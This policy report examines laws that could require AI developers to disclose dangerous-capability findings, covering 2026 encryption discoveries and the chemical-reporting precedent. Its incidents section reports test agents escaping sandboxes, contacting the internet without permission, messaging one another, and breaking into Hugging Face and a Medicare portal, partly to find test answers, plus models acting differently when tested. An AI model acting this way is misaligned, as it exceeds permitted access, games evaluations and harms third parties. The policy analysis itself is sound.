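# Requiring AI developers to disclose dangerous-capability research and open it to outside researchers: legal options and precedents

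## What dangerous-capability research is and who can see it today

A dangerous capability is something an AI model can do that could contribute to mass harm, such as helping to build a biological weapon or break widely used encryption. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, look for such capabilities before releasing a model and often while still training it. Dangerous-capability research is their work to find, measure or produce these capabilities, together with its results. Most of it takes place inside the companies, which largely decide who learns the results. Makers of chemicals, medicines and nuclear equipment have had legal duties to report comparable knowledge for decades, but such duties are new and patchy for AI developers.

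### How developers test for dangerous capabilities

The cheapest method is the automated test, in which software gives each new model a fixed set of questions or tasks and marks the answers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that over 100 experts helped to prepare, describes a test on which an OpenAI model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Such tests no longer distinguish between models once every model scores near the top. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and then behave differently.

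In expert red-teaming, people with relevant knowledge act as adversaries and try to get dangerous help from the model. Unlike a fixed test, they can adapt to the model. A red team's failure to find anything doesn't show that the risk is low, especially if the team had little time or limited access. Government already takes part in some of this work. In one system card (the document a developer publishes about a model and its tests), Anthropic lists a round of red-teaming with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests AI models.

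Uplift studies measure how much a model helps people by comparing a group given the model with a control group given only the internet. The largest public trial in a real laboratory is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. The model group got further through the intermediate steps, and a pooled estimate put its advantage on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a range that includes no effect.

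Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on computer-based tasks instead and found that those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. A regulator who had seen only one of these studies would have misjudged what the other found. Part of the gap is surely because answering a question is different from keeping cells alive, and the laboratory trial used models that are now well over a year old. The evidence is also thin. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a review, found few such experiments, with small samples, missing control groups and methods too different to compare.

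Developers run many of these tests on unreleased models with safeguards disabled. OpenAI disabled certain safeguards in its 2026 cybersecurity evaluations so that the results would reflect the models' actual capabilities. An outsider with an ordinary account cannot repeat such a test, because the public version refuses the request or does not exist.

### What records the tests leave

An uplift trial produces chat logs, search histories and a grade for each participant. Tests of agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) produce a log of every action and often the model's written reasoning. Other materials include the test questions, the prompts that drew out the best performance and sometimes a specially trained model.

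The public mostly sees developers' conclusions about risk. Anthropic, for example, described the help its Claude Sonnet 5 model would give weapon makers as limited, "with uncertainty". *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, by the outside group MCNAIR, examined the public evidence and found that Anthropic's decision on chemical and biological risk rested mostly on how the model performed in tests by human red-teamers, whose judgement readers have to trust.

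Developers often conclude only that they cannot rule out a dangerous capability. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added protections because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution that year without what it called "definitive evidence". This matters when deciding what triggers a legal duty to report. A law that applied only once a developer had established a dangerous capability would have missed both decisions.

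### Findings and incidents

A finding is knowledge of what a model can do, whereas an incident is something that has happened. In its 2026 system card, *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That is a finding, and it is important even if nobody has been harmed. The encryption weaknesses that AI developers reported to the US government in 2026 are also findings.

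The best-known incident of 2026 happened in July, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, chiefly a research model that it never meant to release. The agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to look for answers to the test. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

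OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes earlier warning signs. In late May, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission and leaving messages for one another. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call let the evaluation continue. A duty to report harm to third parties would have started in July, while a duty to report that models could get past their controls might have started about six weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. The second duty would also have had to specify whose knowledge counts as the company's, since the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp what their colleagues had seen in May.

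Outside researchers examined the affair on terms that OpenAI set. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excluded the warnings of May and June.

The second incident did less damage and took much longer to come out. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It took public and non-public data, but no personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had a record of the breach by 12 August, after a review of past runs. OpenAI told the Australian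 government on 10 September by emailing an address for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff noticed the email the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after it arrived.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected to the delay and to the manner of the notice, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). A statute could address much of this by setting a reporting deadline that starts when the breach is discovered and naming an office that must receive the report. It would do less about the eight weeks in which OpenAI had apparently not noticed the breach.

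### Five duties a law could impose

- Notify a government. A notification duty obliges a developer to tell a public body something, usually in confidence.
- Warn those who must defend themselves. These might be the maker of a flawed program, or companies that synthesise DNA and could screen their orders more strictly.
- Publish. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants a law of this kind: The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports his call for firms to have to publish records of what engineers asked and what agents did.
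- Grant access. An access duty lets outsiders examine models, records or data, so that they can check a developer's conclusion and perhaps reach a different one.
- Withhold. A law can also forbid disclosure, at least for a time, where the result would help an attacker.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), which draws on interviews with 66 experts, proposes reporting dangerous AI capabilities in the same order that security researchers report software flaws. Whoever discovers a capability tells a coordinator, ideally inside government, and the coordinator passes serious reports to the agencies and companies that can act on them. The public learns later. In one example, a developer discovers partway through training that a model can attack critical infrastructure. The US cybersecurity agency checks the result, and the government and the developer then use the same ability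 to find and repair weaknesses. The plan gives defenders extra time only while attackers either do not know about the capability or cannot get a model that has it.

Publication cuts that time short. The research can be an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread could enable harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) identifies four things that could be hazardous to share: the results, the test datasets, the techniques for drawing out a capability and any model trained to have it. An outside researcher would need these same things to check the work. The paper suggests that developers could report only that a model had passed a high threshold. This would reveal little, but it would be hard to verify. Confidential access is the obvious compromise, though it means more people hold the dangerous material.

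According to Bengio and colleagues, researchers who conduct or publish uplift studies, which test how much AI helps people with weapons, may inadvertently violate national security laws or treaties such as the Biological Weapons Convention. Many therefore study harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and then have to argue how far the results apply to weapons. A duty to publish everything could push a developer to break one law to obey another, and a duty to give outside researchers access could expose them to the same problem. Any statute requiring these results would need to specify who may lawfully run the studies and who may read them.

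### What US law already requires

The United States has no general federal duty to disclose an alarming capability found in testing. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, set out the position for Reuters on 16 September. What exists is a set of rules written for other purposes:

| Rule | What starts the duty | Who learns |
|---|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Commission rule | A public company decides that a cybersecurity incident is material to investors; it then has four business days | Investors and the public |
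| Data-breach laws of all 50 states | A breach exposes certain types of personal information | The people affected and, in some cases, regulators |
| Federal health and finance rules | Certain companies in those industries have personal information compromised | Individuals or regulators |

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can also pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its systems, for instance by concealing known weaknesses. This power lets the agency punish deception after the fact, but doesn't require companies to report regularly. State attorneys general can investigate too. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, about six weeks after the agents entered Hugging Face.

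These rules would have covered few dangerous-capability findings. The Medicare agent accessed no personal information, so an American-style breach law would not have applied. A test showing that a model can help design a pathogen exposes no personal data and may not affect investors. California has begun to fill the gap by requiring large developers to disclose how they assess such risks, and bills in Congress would add federal reporting duties.

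### The case for a duty and the main worry

The argument for a duty to disclose starts with what developers know and outsiders do not, including which problems arose in training and how a model did on internal tests. Bengio and colleagues add that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use, so outsiders cannot gain the same knowledge just by studying released products. Most of the people a misused model would harm are not its customers, and a developer that stops to investigate may fall behind one that does not. Leaving disclosure to the developer's discretion therefore seems a poor arrangement, even if most developers are conscientious.

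A duty to disclose could make things worse. Reports can leak, and a government office that collects every frontier developer's most dangerous results would be an attractive target for spies. A duty could also discourage companies from looking for dangerous capabilities. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial. A law that required companies to report worrying results from such trials, but not to run them, would have burdened the one company credited with a trial, while the other six could have complied without changing anything.

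Many of the experts interviewed for *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* volunteered that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too loose. If a disclosure law used similarly loose definitions, some companies might report everything for fear of liability, making the few reports that need action harder to find. Others might stay silent for fear that a report would fall outside the law's protections.

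## The encryption weaknesses AI developers reported to the US government in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. No general federal law required them to report this. Developers and officials decided among themselves whom to tell and what to tell them, and much of what the public knows about the arrangement comes from leaks to the press.

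Public-key cryptography, the type of encryption most at issue, lets strangers set up a private connection and lets a website prove its identity. It depends on mathematical problems that are easy to create but, as far as anyone knows, impractical to solve. A large quantum computer could break the two most widely used systems, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets US civilian standards, has therefore approved replacements known as post-quantum cryptography. The National Security Agency (NSA) has conflicting interests in any new weakness because it breaks foreign codes and also protects the US government's classified systems.

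### The attacks Anthropic published in July

On 28 July, Anthropic published two attacks that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes the first, which weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum digital signature scheme. HAWK had withstood two years of expert review in a NIST competition. In about 60 hours, and for roughly $100,000, the model found an attack that cut the expected work of breaking HAWK's smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸. For the next size up, the estimate fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ (The Hacker News, 2026), which is still far too many steps for a practical attack.

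The second attack concerns AES, the standard cipher for encrypting data. AES scrambles data in at least ten rounds, and cryptographers study weaker versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full cipher's security margin. The new attack on a seven-round version is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one but still far from practical. Neither result required changes to any product.

Anthropic had told HAWK's designers in June. It also asked academics whether the results were valid and gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners. On the day of publication, it announced the HAWK attack on NIST's public mailing list. HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme. Disclosure was easy in this case because nobody was relying on HAWK yet.

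In the same post, Anthropic asked how researchers should react if a model found a weakness with immediate real-world effects, and suggested that academia, government and industry would all have to help answer. Private talks on the subject may already have begun. According to the Axios report *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the Trump administration and the developers had conversations in the summer.

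### The unpublished findings and the reported pause

In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the two developers say their researchers separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. According to the statement, the flaws are in the underlying mathematics, have always existed, and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. They say they reported the weaknesses promptly, but they have not named the affected algorithms.

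Press accounts add details, mostly from unnamed sources. VandeHei writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. That is a forecast, whereas the joint statement describes flaws that researchers had already found, so both accounts could be accurate. A law requiring developers to report only established weaknesses would cover the flaws but perhaps not the forecast, which VandeHei says is what frightened the NSA.

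The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted them to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). In a Reuters report carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), two sources said that Google had paused too and that its work had come to a near standstill in November. One of them said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October.

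How far the pause went is uncertain. VandeHei also reports the request but could not establish whether every company complied. The joint statement mentions restricted access and new safeguards, but not a pause. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported on 8 December that the agency was disputing the reports.

Reuters' sources also described rules that the NSA had drafted and shared with the companies. People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, commercial users would find it harder to use models to search for weaknesses, and the NSA would see significant findings first. This last rule would effectively be a duty to notify the NSA. Reuters could not determine whether the NSA meant the rules to be binding or who would enforce them.

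### The warnings of December

On 2 December the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies had consulted the companies and saw no "immediate and widespread threat". They did not say which cryptography was affected.

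The NSA separately told owners and suppliers of the most sensitive government systems to move faster to post-quantum encryption. In its guidance, the agency told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, some of them widely used for websites, signed software and cryptocurrencies. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) points out that none of those methods is approved for national security systems, and that the agency did not claim anyone had broken them. Outsiders could therefore read the list either as routine maintenance or as a clue about the reported weaknesses.

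Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the call the same day. The mathematical cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti told Newsweek's Paoletto that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare" (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Bitcoin, which depends on elliptic-curve signatures, fell sharply in price.

NIST published a statement late on 3 December. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026), an independent cybersecurity expert, observes that NIST named no algorithms and that the confidence it expressed seems to concern papers Anthropic published in November. The companies say those papers are unrelated to the secret findings. Soghoian worries that people who don't know what is wrong will take down important systems by rushing their upgrades.

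In their statement two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI accepted responsibility for the discoveries behind the government's warning. They said they would move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. They also said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

### Who decided what to disclose

The companies chose to run the tests and report the results. They then worked in what Anthropic and OpenAI call "close consultation" with the government on what to disclose and when. It is unclear from that phrase whether either side could overrule the other. VandeHei writes that the public warning came sooner than the companies expected, so the government probably controlled at least that decision. He also reports that the NSA sometimes slows the release of models, and compares its role to "a secret regulatory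 regime".

Some outsiders learned more than the public did. The NSA briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told the Financial Times that the discovery was new and valid. The centre said the problem was in algorithms now in use, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). The chief executive of Cloudflare, which handles a large share of web traffic, said his company had also received a briefing. He advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected.

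Others had to guess which algorithms were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library for the Go programming language, used the NSA's list of methods to infer which ones might be vulnerable, and the security writer Bruce Schneier passed on a tip from a source. Soghoian understands that the people who know the details have had to promise secrecy and could lose access to further information if they speak. He objects partly to the NSA holding the information, because an agency that breaks codes has a reason to keep weaknesses secret. Nobody without classified access can tell whether the NSA already knew about these. He would rather have NIST speak for the government and have cryptographers briefed and free to talk.

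VandeHei defends the NSA's role by arguing that no other federal agency has the technical skill and staff both to test the most advanced models adversarially and to handle a sudden encryption crisis. If he is right, Soghoian's preferred arrangement would still need the NSA's mathematicians, but someone else could decide who hears the results.

### What an outside cryptographer can check

The HAWK attack is easy to verify. Green (2026), in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, explains that anyone can run the published code against a weakened version of HAWK that its designers provided as a challenge, and see within hours whether it recovers the key. The AES attack would take far too long to run, so cryptographers have to check the analysis for mistakes. Anthropic's model found the AES attack in a week, and two of the company's researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident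 that it worked. Green thinks that proofs a computer can check will help, but experts still have to make sure that the theorem proved is the one that matters.

Outside review also worked for the papers Anthropic published on 30 November. The papers concern lattices, the mathematical structures behind several of NIST's post-quantum standards. On 16 November, Anthropic sent its results to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new body of 21 cryptographers who advise on how to disclose a break in encryption. The main result was an attack for quantum computers. In theory, its speed advantage over earlier methods becomes large as certain systems grow.

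In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group concluded that breaking the standards in use with the new attack would take vastly more computation than attacks already known, which are themselves far out of reach. The group expected someone to improve the attack and recommended that users choose the strongest available settings. It also found that other results in the papers gave more reason to trust one family of lattice systems. The review took two weeks, and readers can compare the group's conclusions with the papers.

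The group has no legal power to demand anything, however. It could review the lattice results because Anthropic decided to share them. Steve Weis, an Anthropic employee, announced the group's creation but said it was independent of the company. When *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) described the launch, the group had not explained how it would choose cases or publish its conclusions.

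Outside cryptographers can check almost nothing about the unpublished findings. Without the name of an algorithm or a claim about the resources an attack would need, they have no statement precise enough to test. The closest thing to outside confirmation is Whitehouse's statement, which relied on an NSA briefing.

Developers could offer better evidence without revealing their methods. If a company had a practical attack, an outsider could set it a puzzle that only someone with such an attack could solve, much as HAWK's designers did with their challenge. This test would fail if the attack is only theoretical or needs enormous computing power, as VandeHei's sources say. Developers could instead let a few trusted reviewers read the work in confidence.

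The review group has also asked AI developers to publish which systems resisted attack, what the models tried and how much effort they spent. This would help defenders choose among algorithms and would be less risky than publishing a successful attack, though an account of failed attempts might still save an attacker time.

### Whether to slow the research

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, argued against slowing research down in a Fortune essay of 4 December, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*. She favours careful disclosure but argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies, so holding back legitimate research would not stop an adversary from finding the same weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI cite her in their joint statement and add that cryptographic systems earn trust by surviving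 repeated attempts to break them.

Soghoian doubts that a ban would keep the knowledge in American hands, since foreign companies could continue. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The other source said some foreign cryptographers feared that, under the clearance rule, the government would classify their own work and then forbid them to see it.

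The first argument for restriction is the risk of theft. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials fear that China could steal the developers' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption, and the companies handle their own security. A stolen mathematical method can be copied endlessly and never recalled. Defenders are also slow to adapt. A presidential order from June gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum cryptography, with earlier deadlines for the most important systems. The new encryption can't protect messages that have already been copied, and the NSA warns that adversaries are now collecting encrypted messages to read later.

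Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepts much of this. He said on a podcast that encryption was a special case and that the government was right to decide "who sees what when".

These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because a company can keep its methods secret and still look for weaknesses. Goldwasser's position is compatible with that secrecy. Stopping the search would leave thieves with less to steal, but it would gain useful time only if rivals are far behind. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months of each other, which suggests that rivals are close. If the 90-day estimate is even roughly right, a pause would gain months, while the move to new encryption takes years. Continuing the research under tight control of the methods therefore looks easier to defend than a general pause. However, this depends on the companies being able to keep their secrets, and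 outsiders have little evidence about whether they can.

### The dispute of 1977–1981

The NSA has tried to restrain civilian cryptographers before. In the mid-1970s, researchers at Stanford and MIT invented public-key cryptography in the open, in a field that governments had largely kept to themselves. In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, warning that publishing such work might break arms export rules. The agency denied prompting the letter. The researchers took legal advice and still presented their work at a conference that October.

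George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had applied for a patent on an encryption device. In April 1978 the patent office, at the NSA's request, ordered him to keep it secret. The order was based on the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which requires the patent office to withhold a patent and order the inventor to stay silent when a defence agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security. An order lasts up to a year and the government can renew it. Inventors can appeal and claim compensation, but they face up to two years in prison if they disclose the invention. The government lifted Davida's order within about two months, after he and his university's chancellor protested publicly.

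Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, then sought an agreement with the universities. The American Council on Education, which represents them, convened a study group, which in 1981 recommended an experiment in which cryptographers would send manuscripts to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask them to make changes or not to publish. Both submitting a paper and complying with the NSA's requests would be voluntary. Davida, who sat on the group, dissented and argued that the NSA should do its job by staying ahead of others. A compulsory version would have been a prior restraint, a government restriction imposed before publication, which US courts rarely allow.

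The 1981 scheme applied only to papers ready to publish and left researchers free to choose their problems, whereas the pause that the press reported in 2026 would stop the research itself. US secrecy law has restricted private research this much in only a few fields, such as nuclear weapons. Davida also had a written order that he could show to his chancellor and to reporters. If the NSA's request to the AI companies exists in writing, nobody has published it, and the researchers who object have done so anonymously.

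The Invention Secrecy Act would do little here because it applies to inventions in patent applications, and a company that finds a flaw in somebody else's algorithm has no obvious reason to patent the flaw. AI developers may also have less reason to resist secrecy than Davida and his colleagues, who built their careers by publishing. A developer has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the government and may be content to keep a dangerous method to itself.

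### The case under two designs for reporting

Two proposals from 2024 set out how developers might report such findings. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* describes a scheme in which whoever makes a finding reports it to a coordinator, who alerts the defenders able to act on it. Reporting could be voluntary or mandatory.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report safety-critical information to people in government, industry and civil society. Other developers could then manage similar risks better, and policymakers could write rules that fit the problems. The reports would cover more than sudden discoveries and reach more readers, so the scheme would depend less on one office making good decisions.

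Most of the steps in these designs have some counterpart in the events of 2026:

| Step | What happened with the unpublished findings |
|---|---|
| The finder reports | Yes, informally. Anthropic and OpenAI told the government; VandeHei names the NSA and CAISI as recipients. |
| A coordinator assesses the report | Partly. Federal agencies assessed the threat with the companies, under no published procedure. |
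| Defenders receive what they need | Partly. The British agency and Cloudflare received briefings; most others got a general instruction to upgrade. |
| Other developers learn of the risk | Unclear. Two developers issued a joint statement, but neither has described what they told each other or anyone else. |
| Independent experts examine the finding | Not in public. If some have seen it, they are keeping quiet. |
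| Policymakers use the information to write rules | Perhaps. The NSA reportedly drafted rules and showed them to the companies, but did not publish them. |

The first step went fairly well. Two competitors reported results that could embarrass their industry, and the government told people to adopt an existing remedy. A legal duty might add little if every developer did the same, but it would bind a company that preferred to keep quiet.

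Coordination was the weaker part of the process. Nobody had publicly appointed a coordinator, and the NSA seems to have done much of the job despite its interest in exploiting weaknesses. A statute could name CISA or CAISI as the recipient of such reports, require the NSA to help with the analysis, and set criteria for which defenders get details. A volunteer who maintains encryption software for millions of people might need the details more than a large company does, but would be harder to vet and easier to overlook.

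Anthropic and OpenAI say they reported the weaknesses promptly, but they have withheld the dates of discovery, so the public cannot tell whether reporting took days or months. The companies may have good security reasons for keeping the dates from the public, but a coordinator would need dates it could verify to check whether a developer had met a reporting deadline.

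## Chemicals: the duty to report evidence of substantial risk

Since 1977, American chemical companies have had to report research results that suggest a substantial risk to the government. The duty comes from section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act, which gives the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power over most industrial chemicals. Congress acted because some manufacturers had been slow to disclose dangers. The EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances* gives the example of vinyl chloride, a raw material for plastic that caused a rare liver cancer in workers.

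The U.S. Code requires anyone who makes, processes or distributes a chemical to inform EPA immediately if they obtain information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. The only exception is if they know that EPA already has the information. The duty does not depend on anyone having fallen ill. A study in which rats develop tumours can be enough, even if the company is still developing the chemical and believes that nobody has come into contact with it.

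### Who must report, and when

EPA guidance (2003) asks companies to consider how serious an effect is and how likely it is. The more serious the effect, the less its likelihood matters. For cancer, birth defects and death, the chemical's presence on the market is enough evidence that people may be exposed to it. Companies may not weigh economic benefits against the risk. Nor should they wait for proof, since early results from an unfinished study can trigger the duty to report if they reliably link the effect to the chemical. Companies need not report results that have already appeared in the scientific press or that merely confirm a well-established effect.

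A similar standard for AI would cover many results that fall short of proof. It might not have covered Anthropic's decision to take precautions with Claude Opus 4, because failing to rule out a danger is weaker than having evidence of it. The test scores behind such a decision might still have to be reported.

A company is treated as knowing any information known to an officer or employee "capable of appreciating the significance" of it, as well as anything a prudent company in its position would know. Under such a rule, OpenAI's reporting period in the Hugging Face case would probably have started in May 2026, when one team saw the first warning signs.

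Employees who understand the information also have a personal duty to report it. A company can take over that duty by setting up an internal reporting procedure. It must then tell employees whether it passed their report on to EPA. If it did not, it must also remind them of their protected right to report to EPA directly.

EPA originally interpreted "immediately" as 15 working days, and since 2003 has allowed 30 calendar days. In an emergency, such as a toxic spill, the company must telephone as soon as it knows. A company can face civil penalties for each day it withholds a report, and by 2004 the maximum was $32,500 a day. The government can also bring a criminal prosecution or ask a court to order disclosure.

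EPA's *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment*, a document supporting the programme's latest renewal, confirms that section 8(e) does not require companies to look for information about risks. It adds that nearly all reports come from large and medium-sized companies, mainly because they can afford toxicity tests. In its answers to common questions, EPA warns that deliberately avoiding information is no excuse. However, it is hard to show that a company chose not to run a study because it feared the result.

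Section 4 of the Act partly makes up for this by letting EPA require testing, and the agency uses section 8(e) reports to help decide which tests to require. An AI law could also combine a reporting duty with a power to require testing. That would partly address the worry that the duty penalises developers that run human uplift trials and spares those that don't.

### The audit programme of the 1990s

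By 1991, EPA had found that some companies were discovering serious effects, weighing them against other evidence and deciding not to report them. The companies complained that EPA had changed its interpretation of the law and that the threat of very large penalties discouraged them from searching their old files. EPA denied changing its interpretation but addressed the concern about penalties.

EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) set out the agency's offer. A company that joined would search its files, hand over anything it should have reported, and pay $15,000 for each study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other study, up to $1 million in total. Companies that did not join would face ordinary enforcement.

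The programme brought in thousands of studies and ended in settlements with 123 companies. Several paid the full $1 million, according to *Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order to Resolve DuPont's Alleged Failure* (Nakayama, 2005), a memorandum by EPA's head of enforcement. To owe that much, a company must have withheld at least 67 studies if all of them concerned humans, or 167 if none did, so together these companies had kept hundreds of studies from the agency.

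Under-reporting was clearly common 14 years after the duty began, and ordinary enforcement had missed most of it. But the number of studies submitted is a poor measure of wrongdoing. Once a company reached the limit, it could submit more studies at no extra cost and avoid liability for them, so it had good reason to include doubtful cases. But the companies searched their own files, and nobody knows what they overlooked or what companies outside the programme kept.

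Hewlett-Packard, the computer maker, agreed to audit its facilities after a 1998 complaint about other violations of the Act, with total penalties for the audit capped at $600,000. The audit produced nine substantial-risk reports. EPA's *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results* estimates that each would otherwise have been a million-dollar case.

EPA had planned a second phase of its programme to cover data on environmental contamination. Companies asked what they would have to report, and in June 1991 the agency suspended that part of its guidance while it wrote a clearer version. It abandoned the second phase in 1996 and did not publish the replacement guidance until 2003, a delay that later weakened its case against DuPont.

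### DuPont and PFOA

DuPont used PFOA, a persistent synthetic chemical, at a West Virginia plant that made Teflon-related products. In 1981 the company studied pregnant workers and their babies and found the first direct human evidence that PFOA crosses the placenta, but it did not tell EPA. By 1987 it also understood that tap water in homes near the plant contained more PFOA than the company's own guideline allowed.

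EPA had two good chances to learn about the 1981 results. DuPont joined the audit programme and settled in 1996, but EPA did not learn of the results. In 1997, EPA used the plant's hazardous waste permit to ask for "known toxicological information" about PFOA, and DuPont omitted the 1981 results from its answer. EPA received them in March 2001 from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained DuPont's documents while suing the company over contaminated drinking water.

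The theoretical maximum penalty for the 1981 results alone was $183.8 million, covering 7,204 days of silence. Nakayama explains why EPA did not expect to collect it:

| What a judge might have decided | Largest penalty for withholding the 1981 results |
|---|---|
| EPA wins on every point | $183.8 million |
| DuPont owes penalties only for the five years before the complaint | $16.6 million |
| The silence did not directly disrupt EPA's work on the risk | $6.1 million |

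If DuPont had won both of its arguments, the same calculation would have left about $550,000. The drinking-water claim was also weak because EPA had muddled the rules on contamination during the audit programme. The judge had "great difficulty making sense" of the agreements EPA and DuPont had signed.

In December 2005, DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million fine and spend another $6.25 million on environmental projects. It did not admit liability, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data*. The fine was more than ten times any earlier penalty under section 8(e), but under 6% of the theoretical maximum for the 1981 results. Nakayama expected the fine to deter other companies and noted that companies had been sending EPA significantly more information since the first complaint in July 2004.

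The case suggests that a company determined to withhold a result can do so for a long time. Even a severe daily penalty does little to deter a company that expects never to face it. The Medicare breach of 2026 came to light because OpenAI reviewed its own past runs. An AI statute could improve the odds of detection by requiring developers to keep test records and letting a regulator inspect them without waiting for a lawsuit. Clear rules would help too. EPA's guidance is still not binding, and 3M, which also made PFOA, has asked the agency to set clearer requirements by regulation. In its *Response to Comment for TSCA Section 8(e) Information Collection Request (ICR) Renewal*, EPA instead promised a draft update of the guidance in 2026.

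### What happens to the reports

EPA received 25,222 initial notices between January 1977 and mid-December 2025, including those from the audit programme. It now receives about 552 a year from 35 companies. EPA estimates that each notice takes roughly 50 hours and costs about $5,100, which is far less than the cost of developing a frontier model. Those outside the duty, such as universities and trade associations, can report voluntarily, but EPA receives only about five voluntary notices a year. These groups do less testing than the companies that must report, so the comparison isn't exact, but it gives little reason to rely on voluntary reporting.

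EPA quickly screens each notice and decides which ones need a fuller assessment. Companies have also told the agency that the findings led them to warn workers, change labels or stop making a chemical. But EPA has not always reviewed the notices promptly. Inside TSCA's *EPA Touts Trump Improvements To Clear Chemical Risk Notification Backlog* (2025) reports an announcement that a special team had worked through more than 3,000 submissions, over five years' worth at the current rate. EPA flagged 920 of them as high interest. A 30-day deadline for companies achieves little if their warnings then wait years for government review. An office that received dangerous-capability reports would need staff who could read them within days.

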